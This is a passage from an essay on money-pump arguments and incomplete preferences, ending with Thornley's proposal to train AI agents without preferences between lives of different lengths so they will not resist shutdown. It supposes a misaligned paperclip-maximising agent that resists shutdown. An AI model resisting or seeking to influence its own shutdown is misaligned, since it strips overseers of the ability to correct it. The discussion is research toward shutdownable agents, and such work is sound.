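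The philosopher John Broome illustrates the pattern with Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham doesn't rank obeying God above saving Isaac, or the reverse, so he may set out for the mountain, and he may also turn back when he gets there. If he does both, he has disobeyed God and put Isaac through the journey, which is worse than staying at home.

These preferences permit the loss but don't force it, so a would-be exploiter might only get the agent to swap A for B. Gustafsson accepts this and builds a money pump that does force the loss, by exploiting the agent's caution. A cautious agent avoids a step that might leave it worse off if the step can't lead to anything it prefers. In the simple case it therefore keeps A, because it doesn't prefer B to A and taking B might lead to A−. Gustafsson's money pump instead gives the agent four offers in a row, all of which it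 knows about beforehand.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A less $1 | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A less $2 | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B less $1 | A |

At offer 4 the agent might accept or refuse, because it doesn't rank A against B less $1. At offer 3 it would therefore accept B, since refusing risks B less $1 and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. Offer 2 is then a choice between A less $2 and B, which it doesn't rank, so it might accept or refuse. At offer 1 it therefore accepts A less $1, since refusing risks A less $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to A less $1. It pays a dollar to keep A, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

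The agent pays because it can't rely on its own later choices, much as the sophisticated television viewer leaves the television off. But the viewer would want the second episode when the time came, whereas this agent never wants the options it pays to avoid.

### Remembering what it turned down

In 2023 Thornley proposed that such agents never take an option they rank below one they have already turned down. In the simple case, an agent that has given up A for B can't then take A−. In the four-offer case, it can't take A less $2 at offer 2, because it has turned down A less $1, and it can't take B less $1 at offer 4, because it has turned down B. It knows that refusing the first offer can lead only to A or B, so it has no reason to pay.

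The policy also never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and must later choose between B and C. With foresight, it would not have turned down A if it ranked both B and C below A. Now suppose the policy rules out B because the agent ranks B below A, and so requires C, although the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, the agent ranks C below A as well, so it would not have turned down A in the first place.

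An agent that doesn't know what is coming can still lose out, but we can blame the loss on its ignorance, as when someone doesn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

A simpler rule is to keep what you have unless someone offers you something you strictly prefer. The AI researcher John Wentworth has modelled agents of this kind as committees in which every member can veto a trade. The rule stops an agent from swapping A for B, so it never ends up with A−. But it can also block a series of trades that would leave the agent better off. Someone with a mushroom pizza might be able to trade it for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni, which they like better than mushroom. Because the veto applies to each trade separately, it blocks the first one, and they keep the mushroom pizza. Thornley adds that in some choices nothing obviously counts as what the agent already has.

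Thornley's policy doesn't by itself prevent this mistake, because at the first offer the agent hasn't turned anything down. The agent also has to compare whole plans. Sami Petersen combined the two ideas in a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent sets aside every plan that ranks below another plan still open to it, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as one it has set aside. From what remains, it drops any plan that ranked below another of the remaining plans at an earlier point. It may follow any plan that is left.

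| Rule | Possible results if B leads to A− | Possible results if B leads to A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely between unranked options at each step | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Keep what you have unless the offer is strictly better | A | A |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A+ |

Petersen proved that an agent with stable preferences that follows this rule never carries out a plan it ranks below another plan it could have followed. When the agent knows what each choice leads to, this is true even if it chooses naively. It is also true under uncertainty, as long as the chance of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The naive agent avoids such plans because any plan the rule permits now will still be permitted later. The television viewer's preferences change after the first episode, so the proof doesn't cover her.

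An agent that can't look ahead can't follow the rule either. Wentworth and David Lorell argued that a designer can improve such an agent's results by filling in its missing preferences beforehand. Whether that works depends on the offers the agent will get. Suppose that in half of its encounters taking A means missing A+, and in the other half taking B means missing B+. If it takes A with probability *p*, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever *p* is. If encounters of the first kind made up 60%, always taking B would reduce that probability to 40%, but the agent would never end up with A or B+. So the designer has a reason to fill in the preferences only when one kind of encounter is more common, and even then may not want to rule out those outcomes.

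Another worry is that the rule may gradually fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent turns down B for A, and someone then unexpectedly offers it B−. It doesn't rank A against B−, but the rule makes it keep A every time, as if it preferred A. After enough such surprises, it might behave like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen showed that this has a limit. If we can sort options into groups so that the agent can rank any two options in the same group but none across groups, it always remains free to choose among the groups' best options. Wentworth objected that safety depends on what the agent does, not on what it was free to do before it chose. Once an agent has picked one of two options it can't rank, it acts like an agent that preferred that option.

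### Does the lost option still matter?

Gustafsson objected to Thornley's policy in an online exchange, arguing that an agent that holds B and can swap it for A− has no reason to refuse. A would have been better than A−, but A is no longer available, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−.

Abraham's case illustrates the objection. When he reaches the mountain, he has already turned down staying at home with Isaac, which he prefers to making the journey and turning back. Thornley's policy therefore forbids him to turn back, so he must sacrifice Isaac. This doesn't go against any of his preferences, since he never preferred saving Isaac to obeying God. But it is very hard to believe that a wasted journey should determine whether he kills his son.

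In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats the lost option as a sunk cost. An agent violates separability if it keeps to a plan for the sake of an option it can no longer get. Gustafsson considers six ways an agent might do this and still be rational.

Under one of them, the agent acts against its preference. Like Steele and Stefánsson, Gustafsson replies that the agent's preference should already reflect how much it cares about its plans. Under another, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. That prevents the loss, but having to give up preferences to avoid exploitation looks like evidence against them. The agent might instead make itself unable to deviate, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. But the original decision tree doesn't contain that option, and an exploiter could charge for it.

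The agent might also care about keeping its plans, or about not falling for a money pump. Gustafsson considers two versions of this idea: in the first, the concern is a preference about the agent's own preferences, and in the second, it is one of the agent's ordinary preferences. An example from the economist Mark Machina seems to support the second version. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Benjamin can no longer win, yet the fact that he could have won seems to affect what the mother should do.

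Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, and that giving the treat to the winner of a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to a child she happened to pick. He thinks an agent can't escape a money pump by distinguishing outcomes in the same way, because it would be irrational to care for its own sake about whether one has been pumped. He acknowledges that this claim goes beyond purely formal decision theory. It also goes beyond instrumental rationality, which gives us no grounds for criticising an agent that cares about not ending up with less than it turned down.

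The sixth approach is closest to Thornley's policy. The agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson objects only that deviating wouldn't be irrational, not that the agent acts against its preferences. At the last of the four offers, the agent could take B less $1. It left that option out of its plan only because B was available when it made the plan, and B no longer is.

An agent could accept this and still keep to its plan, since separability doesn't forbid it to settle unranked choices by following a plan. The dispute is then over whether the agent may count on doing so. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to swap A for B even if the agent is certain that it will then keep B. He argues that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent in fact does later, and that the swap would clearly be a mistake if the agent went on to take A−. This is hard to accept when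 the agent's habit of keeping to its plans is perfectly reliable. Gustafsson can reply that breaking the habit would not be a mistake when the time came, so the swap must have been one, but that reply relies on separability.

Thornley answers that even if resolute choice is irrational in Gustafsson's sense, this matters little for artificial agents. Designers need to know only whether agents can make a plan and stick to it, and agents evidently can. If so, the threat of money pumps gives agents with incomplete preferences no reason to complete them.

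Gustafsson doesn't see why separability should be any less plausible for artificial agents than for others. That seems right as a claim about what rationality requires, because the argument doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. But Thornley can concede the point and still train an agent to follow his policy. Gustafsson's other reply is more useful to designers: an agent can also avoid these losses by completing its preferences. The losses alone therefore don't favour Thornley's policy, and a designer needs some further reason to want an agent with incomplete preferences.

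### When keeping to the plan has a price

Following Thornley's policy requires so little sacrifice because it only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open. An agent with cyclic preferences has to sacrifice more. Suppose the candidate follows the policy when the dean asks for $20 up front. They refuse to pay and then refuse B. At the last offer they prefer C to A, but they also rank C below B, which they have turned down, so the policy requires them to keep A. They save $20 but have to act against their current preference for C over A. The milder rule of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to deviate would let them take C, so it wouldn't protect them.

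When preferences shift, the policy's verdict depends on which ranking it uses. When the television viewer finishes her first episode, she has already turned down a break without television. Two episodes are worse than that break by her original ranking but better by her present one, so the policy forbids a second episode only if it uses the original ranking. To help her, it must use a ranking she no longer has, and it then faces all the objections to McClennen's resolute choice.

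A designer who wants an agent to keep its plans in such cases has to decide how far it may go against its preferences along the way. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) describes algorithms that set this limit for a different kind of conflict, in agents that dislike unknown odds. For example, if an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on red, which has a one-in-three chance, than on black, whose chance could be anything from zero to two in three. Expected-utility theory can't accommodate their full pattern of choices.

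In Jaffray's example, with small amounts filled in for illustration, the agent may take a ticket that pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning the $100 is exactly one in three, however many of the 60 balls are black. Alternatively, the agent can wait for the coin to land and then choose between two bets. One pays $100 if the ball is red. The other pays $2 for certain, plus $100 if the ball is black after heads or yellow after tails.

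Its best plan is to wait and then bet on black or yellow, which always pays $1 more than the ticket. But once the coin has landed, it will face a bet with unknown odds and will prefer red. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will bet on red, which is worth about $33.30 to it. The ticket is worth about $34.30, so it takes the ticket and ends up a dollar worse off than it could have been, whatever happens.

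Jaffray treats the agent as a series of selves that can cooperate. Jaffray's algorithm first sets aside the agent's dislike of unknown odds and finds the plan with the highest expected gain under each of several sets of ordinary probabilities. These plans are the candidates. The algorithm then works back from the end of the decision tree, using the agent's real preferences to select the best continuation at each choice point that belongs to a candidate plan. The resulting plan may not be the agent's favourite, but because it is one of the candidates, no other plan does at least as well in every event and better in some.

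This could require a later self to accept something it likes much less than an alternative. Jaffray therefore adds a version with limited cooperation, in which each self accepts a continuation only if its value is within a fixed amount of the best one that self could secure. The procedure can then fail, because some self may reject every plan on the list. An even weaker arrangement requires each self only to avoid steps that belong to no good plan. This protects the agent from money pumps but can still leave it with a plan that another plan is sure to beat.

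For Jaffray, a fundamental problem is whether a person's later selves would cooperate at all. The designer of an agent can set a number in the program for how much each self will give up to follow the original plan. But the designer can't learn from that number whether the plan was worth following, which the woman who planned to do without an epidural had to ask herself during labour.

### Will capable agents avoid exploitation?

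Bales argues that the coherence argument fails as a prediction, whatever we think about rationality. One problem is that an agent might violate continuity. For example, it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. That may be odd, but it isn't a sure loss, and nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An AI system that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might well behave like this.

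Bales also doubts that developers will remove every exploitable preference. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice ranks three options X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board will vote for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Either nobody takes much advantage of this or voting has benefits that make up for it.

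To exploit an agent in this way, someone has to know its preferences, want to use them against it, and have the right things to trade. Lying to the agent or knowing more about the stock market is usually easier, and even perfectly coherent preferences don't protect against either. Making preferences coherent also takes effort that could go into teaching the agent about stock markets, and the calculations become intractable if the picture of the world is detailed enough.

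Bales treats the comparison with company boards as suggestive only, and it may understate the risk that an AI system will be exploited. An adversary who obtained the system's code could look for exploitable preferences far more easily than a supplier could study a board. Bales mentions this possibility but doesn't explore it. The case against perfect coherence is therefore stronger than the case against substantial coherence. Bales expects pressure to push capable systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they often face where exploitation is a real danger.

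Even if the prediction were true, we might not learn much from it. Suppose that an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and another to get the apple back. We can describe the agent as an expected-utility maximiser that most wants a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, even though the trades look like a money pump. If we may attribute any utilities we like, every possible agent maximises expected utility. To predict anything, we have to know what kind of goals the agent has, which the theorem doesn't specify.

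Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds as part of a model of AI behaviour, but doesn't defend this at length. Petersen's result gives us reason to doubt it, because it shows that an agent can leave options unranked and still avoid the pump's losses. We therefore can't predict which kind of agent will emerge from pressure against such losses alone.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

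Gustafsson's reply calls for a further reason to want gaps in an agent's preferences, and Thornley's reason is shutdown. Designers may want to turn off an agent whose goals have come out wrong. Thornley cites two theorems which imply that, under plausible-looking conditions, an agent will rarely be neutral about when this happens. If it is indifferent between a short life and a long one, slightly improving the long life gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and slightly improving the short life gives it a reason to seek shutdown. But both theorems assume complete preferences. If the agent doesn't rank the two lives at all, a small improvement to one needn't make it prefer that life.

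Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley defines preference purely by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Thornley argues that a capable agent of this kind would not resist shutdown at random, because it never chooses a length for certain. Whatever it does, it gives every length some probability, since an agent that gave a length zero probability could never change its mind about it, no matter what it learned. It therefore chooses between ways of spreading probability over the same lengths.

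Thornley then adds the condition that a competent agent should not give up anything to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference among. For example, if an ice-cream shop is giving away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent that meets this condition and has no preference between lives of different lengths won't give up anything to change how long it is likely to live.

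An agent whose training has gone badly might care only about making paperclips. It can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two columns separately for each length of life. It allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip whether its life is short or long.

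This looks like a well-known fallacy. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you hadn't paid. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley points out that this reasoning depends on your preferring an intact windscreen and $10 less to a smashed one. The agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life with more paperclips over a shorter life with fewer.

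The proof covers only cases in which the agent does worse by resisting at some length and better at none. If it did no worse at any length, the agent might resist at random. Thornley also has to assume that the agent meets the condition about not accepting a loss to shift probabilities. This is plausible for ice cream, but designers would have to check it in an agent they had trained.

Trainers instil these preferences by lowering the agent's reward if it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and by preventing it from seeing or remembering the lengths it chose before. The agent then can't alternate by rule, so it does best by choosing at random. Thornley reports that this worked well when he and his coauthors tried it on simple reinforcement-learning agents. Those agents choose between lengths directly, so the result supports the training method more than the claim that a capable agent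 would let people shut it down.

The agent can plan years ahead and care about every step, as long as it ignores its own influence on how many steps there will be. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain they can't change their chance of dying at any given moment. Under MONA, by contrast, training gives an agent no credit for later rewards.

Designers could use incomplete preferences elsewhere too. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have argued against taking expected-utility maximisation as the norm for AI systems. Thornley credits them with the point that the same kind of condition would suit any setting where an agent should have preferences within each context but none between contexts. For example, a company might want an assistant to prefer doing each task well but have no preference about which tasks people give it, since an assistant that preferred some tasks would have a reason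 to steer people towards them.

All of this works only if the gaps in an agent's preferences last. Thornley's policy removes one reason for the agent to fill them but doesn't give it a reason to keep them. An agent that prefers X to Y usually has a reason to protect that preference, because it would expect a changed version of itself to choose Y. An agent that doesn't rank X against Y has no such reason to avoid coming to prefer X, because it already regards the choices it would then make as acceptable. Thornley acknowledged this difficulty in 2023 and suggested training agents to value keeping their pattern of preferences, but was reluctant to rely on that.
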